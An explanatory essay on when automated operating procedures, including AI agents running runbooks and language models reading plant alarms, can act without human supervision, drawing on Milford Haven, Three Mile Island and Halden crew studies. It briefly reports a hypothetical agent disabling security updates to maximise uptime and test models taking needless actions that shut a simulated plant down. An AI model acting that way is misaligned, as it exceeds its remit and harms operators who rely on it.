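# When can automated operating procedures be trusted without human supervision?

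## What operating procedures are and what it means to supervise them

An operating procedure is a written set of steps for running a system or responding to a problem in it. Airline crews use checklists, which are short procedures that they read out and confirm item by item. Nuclear operators have emergency procedures, and the engineers who keep websites and other computer services running have runbooks. Ordinary computer programs have carried out many such procedures for decades. Since 2025, companies have also begun to give this work to software agents, which are programs that use the technology behind chatbots to choose their own next action. The question is when a machine can be trusted to do this without human supervision, including when something happens that the procedure's writers did not anticipate.

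### A runbook in five stages

Suppose a small online shop's website stops responding, and the company has a runbook for this. According to Google's *On-Call*, a chapter on the engineers who answer alerts, an entry in such a document covers the alert's severity and impact, suggestions for finding the cause, and actions that might limit or end the damage. The runbook in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) is simply a collection of text files that engineers read as a website, with pages on maintaining the application, reaching other teams and talking to customers.

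A monitoring program detects the problem by requesting the shop's front page every thirty seconds. After three failures in a row, it alerts the engineer on call, the person whose turn it is to respond, day or night. She decides what kind of problem she is facing and chooses the matching procedure from the runbook, which has one for a crashed program, one for a full disk and one for a faulty new release. Then she carries out the steps. For a crashed program, she takes one server out of service, restarts it, puts it back and goes on to the next. She checks the result by loading the front page herself and watching the error count for ten minutes. If the shop works again, she stops. Otherwise she escalates, which means handing the decision to someone else, here the database team.

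Official standards divide the same work into fewer stages. According to *AIR* (2026), the standards of the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO run from detection through response and recovery to improvement afterwards. The finer division is useful because skill at one stage is no guide to skill at another. For example, restarting a server flawlessly doesn't help if the problem is a full disk. The finer division also makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on agents that help to run networks and computer services, and found 13 operational systems. Eight only gathered information and diagnosed problems, while five could propose changes or make limited ones. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently,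 making it, and undoing it if it failed.

### People, fixed automation and software agents

An engineer following a runbook can use knowledge that the runbook leaves out. For example, she may remember that a sale started at noon and suspect too many customers rather than a crash. But she can't perform the same steps identically every time. In an account of how its automation evolved, Google notes that people make mistakes and overlook things when they repeat a procedure hundreds of times. She is also slower than a program. Engineers on Google's advertising database once needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch from a main database to its replacement. In 2009 the team finished a program that made the switch in under 30 seconds 95% of the time.

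That program is fixed automation, which carries out predetermined steps whenever its trigger conditions are met. The shop could have a small script that restarts the servers after three failed requests. Engineers can also derive such programs from their written guides. *FixItFlow* (2026) mentions AutoTSG, a tool that converts troubleshooting guides into workflows a computer can execute. But unless the shop's script tests for heavy traffic, such as during the noon sale, it will restart servers that are merely busy and push their customers onto the others.

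A software agent is less predictable than a script and less dependent on what its designers foresaw. It is built around a language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The model on its own produces only text, so to make an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as one for reading error logs and one for restarting a server. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then produces its next request. The paper describes this as a loop of planning,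 acting and observing.

At the shop, an agent might search the runbook, request the last hour of logs, find that the errors began with the three o'clock release, and propose restoring the previous version. It would work quickly. The agent in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, which searches a team's runbooks, makes its first comment after a median of 36 seconds.

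What such an agent can do depends on which actions its tools permit and how freely it can choose among them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats these as separate factors. An agent that can only read the shop's logs cannot restart anything, however freely it plans. If an agent has a restart tool and must follow the runbook line by line, it can perform restarts but has little discretion.

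The model can still go wrong, however, because it produces each step afresh, whereas a script repeats the same instructions. Reid and colleagues list failures that include invented answers, losing track of a long task, and sensitivity to small changes in the wording of a request. Broad goals cause a different kind of problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts.

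People and software can share the work of handling an incident. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, grades Google's operations from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where software manages an incident from start to finish. At level 1 the software monitors and investigates, while an engineer decides and acts. At level 2 the software also makes the change, once a person has approved it. At level 3 it needs no approval in certain well-defined scenarios, and people handle novel ones.

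### Approving, watching and standing by

"Human supervision" can mean three rather different jobs, and they differ most in the time they need.

Approval before each action means that the procedure halts until a person agrees. For example, the agent proposes restarting server one and waits while the engineer reads the evidence. Once she approves, the agent restarts server one and proposes restarting server two. Every wait adds to the outage. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, a service that aims to work 99.99% of the time can be down for about 13 minutes a quarter. Six approvals at a minute each would use nearly half of that, even with an engineer already at her screen. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts in the company's services, needs a person's agreement for critical operations but acts alone in minor incidents, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues report.

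Watching a procedure with the power to intervene causes no delay as long as all goes well. The engineer follows the restarts on a screen and can halt them. But this works only if she has time to notice a wrong step, understand it and stop it before it does harm. She may have a minute between two restarts, but may have no time to stop a command that deletes data. Watching also takes her full attention for as long as the procedure runs, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, but someone still has to notice a reason to press it.

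Being on call takes the least of a person's time but is the slowest form of supervision to take effect. Google typically expects a response within 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and within 30 for less urgent ones. According to Google, an engineer with a 5-minute limit must always have a charged laptop within reach and cannot travel, while 30 minutes allows a quick errand. Even a 5-minute response uses more than a third of the 13 minutes of downtime allowed per quarter, and the engineer still has to work out what happened. AI Operator posts the history of its investigation when it escalates, so she doesn't start from nothing. The larger weakness is that she can act only if she is called, and she won't be if the agent's check of its own work wrongly finds no problem.

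IMDA's scale of human involvement ends with a person who only observes and may audit the agent's actions afterwards. An audit can improve the next run, but it isn't supervision of the audited run because the auditor can no longer change the outcome.

### Conditions the authors did not provide for

A novel condition is a situation that a procedure does not provide for, regardless of how often it occurs. For example, a minor problem that occurs every week is novel if nobody wrote it down, but a once-in-a-decade power failure is not novel if the runbook covers it.

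The simplest case is a fault that the runbook doesn't cover. Suppose the shop's security certificate, the file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the real site, expires overnight. Browsers refuse to connect and the alert goes out, but the runbook covers only crashes, full disks and faulty releases, and none of its remedies helps. The check after each attempt fails, which shows that the problem remains. An executor with a rule such as "two attempts, then call someone" will call a person before doing much damage.

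A combination of listed faults is worse, because each page of the runbook is correct on its own. Suppose the afternoon's release is faulty and has also filled the disks with error messages. The remedy for a faulty release is to reinstall the previous version, which needs free disk space to unpack. The reinstallation stops halfway, leaving some servers on the faulty version and others with no working version. Google describes software updates that end in similar half-finished states, with the new program copied but not started, or started but impossible to verify. Most automation then halts and alerts an operator, but the worst automation does not even do that. An engineer who saw both alerts might clear the disks first, and so might an agent, but a script for faulty releases would do so only if its author had planned for full disks.

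The hardest case to handle is a familiar fault hidden by false readings. For example, the shop's program has crashed, which the runbook covers, but the monitoring program is fetching a stored copy of the front page and records the site as healthy, so no alert goes out. If a customer's complaint prompts a restart and the restart fails, the check afterwards still passes because it fetches the same stored copy. Bilal and colleagues describe the general situation as a control loop. The system has a true state x. The executor sees only observations o, whose probabilities depend on x, and uses them to choose an action a. The next state depends on x and a, but not directly on o. Even accurate instruments leave room for error, since different failures can produce similar readings.

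In a related accident at Google, an automated program drew a false conclusion from a correct reading. Engineers had configured a very large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each 12-disk machine unused, to improve speed. A year later, an automatic setup program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage configured and was safe to wipe. It erased all the cluster's data at once, but Google had live copies elsewhere. A person approving each wipe might have known about the unused disks, or might have drawn the same conclusion as the program.

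### Judging a procedure against a real supervisor

The fair comparison is between the procedure running alone and the same procedure with the supervisor it would actually have, who also makes mistakes. Describing a condition that an unsupervised procedure would mishandle is not enough to reject it, because someone can always describe one for a supervised procedure too. Google describes how an engineer might err when an alert sounds for the fourth time in a week. Because an outside system set off the first three alerts, the engineer is strongly tempted to blame that system again without checking.

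Roughly, a supervisor is worth having when p × q × H is greater than D + E. Here p is the chance that a run goes wrong without her, q the chance that she catches the error in time, H the harm of a bad run, D the harm from the delay she adds to every run, and E the average harm from her own mistakes. Suppose the shop's restart script goes wrong once in a hundred runs, a bad run causes an hour of outage, and she would catch half of the bad runs. She then prevents an average of 0.3 minutes of outage per run. If the shop is down for five minutes while the script waits for her approval, she adds far more downtime than she prevents, even if she never makes a mistake. To justify the wait, a bad run would have to do as much damage as about 17 hours of outage, which is unlikely for a restart but possible for a script that deletes the order database.

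This partly explains why sensible people give such different advice. Google sees no reason to make a person press a button to let a well-defined switch to a backup continue, but it concedes that automatic procedures sometimes make a bad situation worse and should be limited to well-defined domains. Protective systems that shut down a reactor already act alone, because waiting for an operator could take too long. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, writing about agents with much wider powers, advise limiting them to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

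A company can estimate p and q by counting outcomes in ordinary incidents, but those counts no longer apply in a novel condition. A script that fails once in a hundred ordinary runs may fail every time the disks are full, and an engineer who has approved ninety-nine good restarts in a row may well approve the hundredth even if it is a bad one.

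## How alarm systems fail when many things go wrong at once

At the online shop, a single alert brought an engineer to her screen. A refinery or chemical plant can have thousands of separate alarms, and its operators must use them to work out what has gone wrong before they can choose a procedure. One fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and the operators may miss the one that matters.

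### Designing a single alarm

Engineers in the process industries use "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a person to respond. If nobody can define the response, the signal should not be an alarm. HSE adds that the alarm must come early enough for the operator to finish responding before the situation gets worse.

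Take a storage tank that is normally half full. At 95%, a separate protective system stops the inlet pump, which shuts down the plant, so the engineers set the alarm to go off at 80%. If a blocked outlet makes the level rise by one percentage point a minute, the operator has 15 minutes to act before the shutdown. The written procedure is to confirm the level and open a second outlet, which takes 10 minutes. The engineers also give the alarm a priority based on how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would come. They make the alarm clear only when the level falls below 78%, because without this gap, or dead band, it would switch on and off each time the liquid rippled around 80%.

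HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. By these figures, a supervisor who depends on an alarm typically has a probability q of 0.9, and at most 0.99, of catching an error in time. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accordingly credits a basic safety alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10.

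Allowing 15 minutes for the tank also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. If two tanks reach 80% together, she finishes with the second after 20 minutes, five minutes too late, even though each alarm would pass a review on its own.

Alarms rarely come alone, because the parts of a plant depend on each other. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) describes how a fault in one place often spreads through linked temperatures, pressures and flows, setting off alarms in sequence. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is a small example. It has a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, and a pump that returns condensed liquid to the top of the column. If the pump stops, the top of the column heats up, the product becomes less pure and part of the column eventually runs low on liquid.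 The pump, the purity and the liquid level each have an alarm, but starting the spare pump would deal with all three problems.

That plant has only 22 alarms. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform with more than 10,000, and a power failure that triggered just 3% of them would produce 300.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An accident at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, led HSE to produce guidance on alarms. On a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire at the unit that first separates crude oil, and the storm disturbed several other units. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, staff shut down the affected units that morning, except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE concluded that they should have shut it down too.

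In the cracker, the outlet valve of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with liquid hydrocarbons. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure-relief pipes, which led to the flare, a tall burner for unwanted gas.

A vessel called a knock-out drum stood before the flare to catch any liquid. It originally had an automatic system that pumped liquid out quickly, but a modification years earlier had replaced this with a slower one (Marsh, 2020, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*). The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that was designed only for gas and weakened by corrosion. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. They reached a source of ignition 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the lightning strike. The explosion injured 26 people. Nobody died, partly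 because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon.

Human Factors 101 reports that for several hours before the explosion, alarms arrived at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. The system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many only gave information. During those hours, several operators failed to notice the liquid building up in the drum.

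Current engineering standards would rule out anything close to this. EEMUA 191, a handbook first published in 1999 by an association of industrial equipment users, allows an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set their limits per operator. Under both, an average of about one alarm in ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. Both also set a target of no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods containing more than ten alarms, the usual threshold for an alarm flood.

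The two operators at the Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, a rate of 250 every ten minutes. Even if they had divided the work perfectly, each would have had only 4.8 seconds per alarm. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which had a major accident in 1998, investigators of an earlier incident counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes. According to OE Digital, operators in such conditions may effectively abandon the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them.

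Fewer alarms might have given someone time to notice the drum, but they would not have corrected the false valve reading. A false valve reading also misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

### Reducing the flood

The most direct remedy is to remove unnecessary alarms. In a review known as rationalisation, a team asks, for each alarm, what the operator should do about it, how long she has and what happens if she misses it. If there is no good answer, the team turns the alarm into a log entry or removes it. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) links this review to continued measurement, including a count of critical alarms per operator hour.

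The team can also rank the alarms that remain. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites research on oil refineries that supports giving 5% of alarms emergency priority, 15% high priority and 80% low priority. About 100 of Milford Haven's 2,040 alarms would then have had emergency priority. But ranking alone would not have made the alarm rate comfortable. If the 275 alarms had followed the same proportions, the two operators would still have had about 14 emergency alarms in 11 minutes.

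Other remedies work during the upset. A program can group alarms that probably share a cause, so that the operator sees, for example, a failed pump first and its consequences beneath it. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) lists several ways to find such groups. One searches past alarm records for recurring sequences, and another uses a signed directed graph, a map of which measurements raise or lower others.

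A control system can also suppress alarms based on the state of the plant. For example, when an operator stops a pump on purpose, she already expects low flow in its pipe, so the system hides the low-flow alarm until the pump runs again.

Some suppression rules depend on the time of day instead. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the cooling equipment of a particle detector near Chicago. The equipment's alarm system notifies the person on duty of critical alarms immediately at any hour, but it holds notifications of non-critical alarms that occur at night until business hours begin.

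HSE bases its case for such remedies partly on a 1998 study of 15 chemical and power plants and 96 control-room operators. The study found that problems like Milford Haven's were widespread and concluded that companies could prevent them. Because it surveyed current practice, it could not measure how much each remedy would reduce accidents.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested how the presentation of readings affects the response. A language model supervised a simulated chemical plant using a written summary of the plant's condition. At first, the summary listed the target and measured values for the product's composition but not the gap between them. In nine runs with a new target, the model switched on the necessary controls in only six, and the product ended up an average of 4.8 percentage points off target.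 When the summary also stated the gap, the model switched on the controls in all nine runs, and the average error fell to 0.3 points. The test had no human operators, but it suggests that displays need to make important differences easy to see, in addition to reducing the number of signals.

### When a suppression rule hides the wrong alarm

A suppression rule is itself a small operating procedure of the form "when the plant is in state A, hide alarm B". Whoever writes the rule has to foresee everything that alarm B could mean in state A.

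If the pipe beyond a running pump bursts while a faulty signal shows the pump as stopped, the rule for the stopped pump hides the low-flow alarm, even though low flow is now a sign of the leak. A rule can also hide an important alarm when the signals are accurate. A refinery might hide the level alarm on its knock-out drum during an emergency shutdown, because some liquid always collects there and the alarm usually means nothing. Such a rule would spare the operators a distraction most of the time, but at Milford Haven it would have hidden one of the most important alarms in the plant.

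Grouping has a similar weakness when two faults occur together. In one test in Vyas and Mercangöz, the distillation column loses cooling at the top, and three minutes later the pump that returns liquid to it fails. Both faults disturb the column. If a program traced every alarm to the pump, the operator could start the spare pump and believe she had solved the problem, even though the cooling was still missing.

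Engineers can exempt critical alarms from suppression, as the designers of the ICARUS rule did, and can let operators open a list of hidden alarms. The exemption protects only alarms whose importance somebody recognised in advance. In a novel condition, a low-priority alarm may be the best clue to what is happening, and two alarms may signal conditions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. An operator could still find these alarms in the hidden list, but she would need a reason to look, and she has very little time during an alarm flood.

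Removing all suppression would bring back the flood of alarms, in which operators miss alarms just as easily. A fair test of a suppression rule would compare the alarms it wrongly hides with those operators miss without it. Counts from ordinary days are also a poor guide to how that comparison would turn out in a novel condition.

### Can a machine read every alarm?

If the problem at Milford Haven was that two people had 4.8 seconds for each alarm, a machine seems an obvious solution. An ordinary program can sort 275 alarms in a fraction of a second, and it doesn't get tired or start acknowledging alarms without reading them.

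Language models are slower, but many are fast enough that reading speed is no longer the main obstacle. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) had four models write short explanations of abnormal readings. On the same graphics card, the smallest took a median of 0.23 seconds per explanation and the largest took 14.7 seconds. Because 14.7 seconds is about six times the average interval between alarms at Milford Haven, the largest model would have had to process those alarms in batches. Designers may also limit how much a model reads at once. Alhazmi capped each plant summary at 3,800 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and gave priority to active alarms and safety margins during an alarm flood.

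Matching alarms to faults is harder. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated 20 emergencies, half of them with two or three faults, and asked for a diagnosis as soon as a statistical monitor confirmed that something was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small model, ranked a true fault first in 15 cases, the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, and a fixed set of rules in 14. Most of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a pressure sensor that reads too low. The same ambiguity arises in computer services, where one alert can fit several faults.

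These scores are good, but the tests left out much of what would make a novel condition difficult. When several faults were present, naming any one of them counted as correct, and the models chose from a catalogue that included every fault in the test. Still, an imperfect diagnosis was often good enough to keep the plant running. The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 emergencies when nobody intervened, and in nine when an agent using GPT-5 nano could act without any further check on its judgement. However, the simulation was paused while the model worked, so slow answers did not affect the results.

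The first diagnosis was much less reliable in Alhazmi's simulated plant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, gave the right first diagnosis in 10 of 39 runs and the right final diagnosis in 26. A table of nine alarm rules gave the right final diagnosis in only three. Yet both the model and the table kept the plant running in all 39 runs, because the same few remedies work for many disturbances.

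Misreading the situation can do harm even when the right response is to do nothing, and a machine that reads every alarm has more opportunities to react to alarms it should leave alone. Models in four configurations intervened in 40 of 60 runs in which the plant would have stayed within its limits by itself. In one of those 40 runs, the model GLM-5.2 took five steps against a disturbance that the ordinary controls could handle. Each step was acceptable on its own, but together they drained a vessel until the protective system shut the plant down.

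Alhazmi's tests did not include faulty instruments, which were central to the accident at Milford Haven. Suppose a machine there had tried to check the valve with a mass balance. The amount of liquid M in a vessel changes at the rate dM/dt = F_in − F_out, where F_in is the flow entering and F_out the flow leaving. If M appears to keep rising although the valve appears open and the inflow reads normal, the valve may be shut, the inflow meter may be reading too low, or the level gauge may be wrong. A flow meter beyond the valve or a person who goes to look at the valve could help determine which fault is present, but reading the existing alarms more quickly could not.

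Klymenko tested this kind of judgement on 260 simulated incidents. Each began with one abnormal measurement, and the task was to decide whether the process had really changed, the instrument was faulty or the data had been corrupted on the way to the operator. Conventional detection programs were right in 90% of the incidents but missed one in five instrument faults. The four language models, which were given the same evidence without the programs' answers, were right in 47% to 59%. When given only the raw readings, two of them attributed almost every incident to an instrument fault.

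All four models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But when a shut valve and a faulty gauge produce identical readings, even a stronger model can't tell from those readings which fault has occurred.

Klymenko also gave the models the detection programs' diagnoses and asked them only to explain these in plain language. The programs had been wrong in 26 incidents. Because the models had been told to keep to the diagnosis, they explained the wrong cause in those incidents, and nothing in the explanations would have alerted an operator to the error.

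## How nuclear operators choose a procedure, and what happens when none fits

A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when it determines which procedure people follow next. Nuclear power plants ran this risk until about 1980 because their emergency procedures were event-based. Operators had to decide which fault had occurred, such as a burst pipe or a failed pump, and then open the procedure for that fault. A wrong diagnosis contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

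### Three Mile Island

The plant had a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind. Pumps push water through the hot core at such high pressure that it doesn't boil. The water then passes through steam generators, where its heat turns a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam for the turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

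Early on 28 March, the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown. The relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open, so the reactor's cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

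Meanwhile the water level in the pressuriser rose, because water elsewhere in the circuit was boiling and the steam was pushing water up towards the open valve. The operators associated a leak with a falling level, and they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely. Thinking that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what it had lost. The leak continued for more than two hours before someone closed the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe, and about half of the core melted.

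The plant had a procedure for a loss of cooling water, but it could help only if the operators already believed they were losing water. A machine following the procedure the operators chose would have done no better.

### Choosing by symptoms

Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty, later said that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer had not already analysed. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes how the industry tried to achieve this. Engineers wrote symptom-based procedures, which operators select by measured conditions, such as pressure or radiation, without having to identify the fault. The Westinghouse Owners Group, which maintains the emergency procedures for most pressurised-water reactors, redefined diagnosis as finding the guidance that matched the plant's current state, whatever the cause.

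A typical step has two columns. The left column gives a check and its expected result. If the crew gets that result, it goes on to the next step. If not, the right column gives another action or names another procedure. For example, a crew whose reactor has just shut down opens the entry procedure and reaches a step that checks whether the cooling circuit is intact. Radiation inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, suggests that it isn't, so the crew moves to the procedure for a loss of coolant. If pressure in the cooling circuit is holding up, the crew moves to a third procedure for turning off the emergency pumps. If the water level then falls, it moves to a fourth for cooling the plant down. These moves are called transitions, and together they form a network.

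The crew also watches for conditions that apply at every step. Some are listed on a foldout page beside the main text. Others are in status trees, decision diagrams that give each vital function, such as cooling the core, a colour from green to red. A red result takes priority over whatever the crew is doing.

Procedures like these would have given the crew at Three Mile Island a reason to keep the emergency pumps running even if nobody suspected the valve, because the reactor's water was close to boiling. But the design has a weakness, which is that where a crew ends up in the network depends on which symptoms are present when it reaches each check.

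### A leak that appeared too late

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tested how crews coped with this. It put 11 crews from each of two plants, mostly of four or five people, through emergencies on the plants' training simulators. Each crew faced up to two emergencies, and each plant had its own variant of both. The researchers excluded some runs, for example because too many people knew the scenario, which left 38 cases. They studied the videotapes for anything a crew did that its current procedure step did not require.

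In the first emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into a low-pressure cooling system that runs partly outside the containment. The plants had a procedure for such leaks, but the checks led crews to the ordinary loss-of-coolant procedure instead. The low-pressure system's relief valve had discharged into a tank inside the containment until the tank burst, and the resulting radiation made the event look like an ordinary leak inside the containment.

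At the second plant, that procedure had crews check the auxiliary building for radiation and switch to the right procedure if they found any. The researchers timed the leak so that radiation would appear there only after the crew had passed the check. Six of the nine crews found no radiation when they reached the check. Radioactive water later spilled onto the building's floor, but under the rules they had no reason to go back. Two other crews had switched to another procedure before reaching the check. Only one crew met the written condition for switching to the right procedure.

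The other eight could still tell that something was wrong. Five of the nine crews became suspicious because the reactor was losing water quickly but humidity and pressure in the containment were hardly rising. Others asked where the water in the burst tank had come from. All nine eventually found the abnormal readings in the low-pressure system, though no step directed them there. Three opened the procedure for leaks outside the containment on their own judgement.

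Even that procedure did not cover the whole problem, because the leak had also broken a heat exchanger and contaminated another cooling system. The plant's procedure for malfunctions of that system was not one of the emergency procedures, but at least three crews used it for guidance. At least seven crews took action to isolate the heat exchanger. One crew never did, because its supervising operator, who read out the procedures, wrongly believed someone had already isolated it. A colleague had also seen the tank burst but not told him.

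One crew at this plant also got caught in a loop that would have been especially hard for a machine to handle. In the loss-of-coolant procedure, the pumps were adding water slightly faster than it leaked out, so the pressure rose and the crew moved to the procedure for turning pumps off. With fewer pumps running, the pressure fell, and the crew had to go back and turn them on again. By following the written conditions, the crew could have repeated this indefinitely. The technical adviser noticed the loop on the second round and proposed leaving the pumps off, so that the crew could get past the check and start cooling the plant down.

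Another crew found a mistake in the written procedure. At one step, operators who found no high radiation in the steam lines were supposed to switch to the procedure for a burst steam-generator tube, even though that finding is evidence against a burst tube. The supervising operator noticed the mistake, got his superior's agreement and carried on. The plant later corrected the wording.

A step's literal meaning could also differ from the intended rule, even when the text contained no mistake. To find a broken steam generator, crews at both plants had to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", and return to the first step if it wasn't. Cooling the plant also lowers this pressure, so training taught crews to count a falling pressure as stable if they were cooling the plant themselves. Of the twelve crews that reached the check with the pressure falling, nine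 continued. A programmer could add the exception, but the program would then need to work out why the pressure was falling.

At the first plant, crews faced the same kind of leak with even less guidance. At the time, the loss-of-coolant procedure had no transition to the right procedure, only an instruction to find and isolate the leak. Six of the 11 crews had missed the affected system's first alarm among all the others. One of the six later found it by tracing the pipes that led to the burst tank and then reading back through the alarm printout. Eight crews reached an explanation that fitted all the symptoms, and two assumed there were two separate leaks.

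Ten of the crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak, although their current procedure did not mention this step. Six closed it straight away, and three of the others hesitated because they had no written instruction. Before acting, crews asked whether they needed the system now, whether they might need it later and whether they could undo the step. One supervisor was content to close the valve because the crew could reopen it.

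### A leaking relief valve

The second emergency that Roth and colleagues studied resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The plant lost all its feedwater, and while trying to restore it, the crew had to open the pressuriser's relief valve briefly. The valve then failed to close fully, although the panel showed it as closed. The crew's procedure for restoring feedwater did not cover the leak through the valve.

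The early symptoms could be explained by the crew's cooling of the plant, which makes the pressure and water level in the pressuriser fall, just as a leak does. Later, the level rose while the pressure kept falling, which cooling could not explain. At the first plant, where crews never regained feedwater, five of eight crews recognised a leak from the pressuriser. The escaping water collected in a tank, and one crew recognised the leak early enough to close the block valve before the tank burst. Another crew noticed the same symptoms but treated them as separate problems, and the tank burst.

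Crews could also have started safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into the reactor. Their procedure allowed this if conditions "degrade", but did not define the word. Six of the eight crews said afterwards that they had believed they must wait for a definite written criterion, such as the water level in the reactor vessel falling to 40%. These experienced operators behaved much as a literal program would. The level had fallen to 76% in one run, and the researchers ended the exercise well before it reached 40% for any crew.

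At the second plant, crews did regain feedwater by an unusual route, and then had to return to the procedure they had been using before the loss. One of its steps was to close the valves that were now letting the feedwater in. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. The procedure writers had foreseen such a conflict and, in their background documents, left it to the operator's judgement.

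The next decision, whether to start safety injection, was harder. The pressure was low enough that the procedure required it, but injection could have interrupted the feedwater again. All seven crews that reached this step decided that their own cooling had caused the low pressure. Five were right, but for the other two, the relief valve was still leaking and injection was the correct response. One of those two crews started injection later, when a different written criterion was met. In the other crew, everyone except the supervising operator had known the scenario in advance, and he had still not found the leak when the exercise ended.

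A machine that followed this step literally would have been right in two of the seven cases, while the crews were right in five. That does not necessarily make the machine the worse choice, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. The machine would have made five unnecessary injections, and the crews omitted two that the plant needed. Over these seven cases, the machine does better if a missed injection is more than 2.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. That figure cannot be applied to real emergencies, because the researchers chose how often a leak could occur.

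Roth and colleagues report that at least one crew in each variant, or about 10% of crews, failed to find the problem and take the right action. That figure understates the failures with the leaking valve. Three of eight crews at the first plant never recognised the leak. At the second, three crews had closed the block valve as a matter of routine, and two of the other seven failed to suspect a leak. However, the plant remained safe in all 38 cases, and the researchers judged that the procedures would eventually have led every crew to actions that protected the core.

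In the runs with the leak outside the containment, six crews split up, so that some members continued with the procedure while others looked for the leak. These six crews started the cooldown procedure after an average of 33 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for the ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose how to work, so better teams may simply have been more likely to split up.

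### Departing from procedures at Halden

A similar problem occurred in a real emergency on 14 March 1993, at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. A steam-generator tube burst, but the radiation alarms were silent both times the crew reached the step that depended on them. The crew's training discouraged repeating the check. They eventually realised what had happened, entered another procedure so they could try the diagnosis again, and brought the plant to a safe state.

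Researchers at Halden in Norway turned this event into a test on their full-scale simulator. Massaiu's 2016 review covers this study and two later ones. In the first, nine of 14 Swedish crews entered the right procedure even though the written condition for entering it had not been met. Across the two most difficult scenarios, most crews that took this kind of initiative succeeded, while most that followed the text literally failed, usually because they ran out of time.

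Some analysts attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to rules, so the next study used five crews from three American plants, where operators are known for strict compliance. The crews still differed widely. When coolant leaked outside the containment at a point that the written steps could not isolate, three crews worked hard to find and stop the leak, and two made little or no attempt. One of those two searched back and forth through the procedures for permission to switch off heaters that were working against the crew's own efforts, while other crews just switched them off.

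Stricter crews did worse overall. They released more avoidable radioactivity, took longer over some problems and left smaller safety margins, and they were not consistently faster at the main tasks. In a scenario with a total loss of feedwater, the two strictest crews spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling the reactor by emergency injection, while the other three spent between 57 and 96. Only the two strictest crews cooled the reactor too far, which put the integrity of its vessel at risk.

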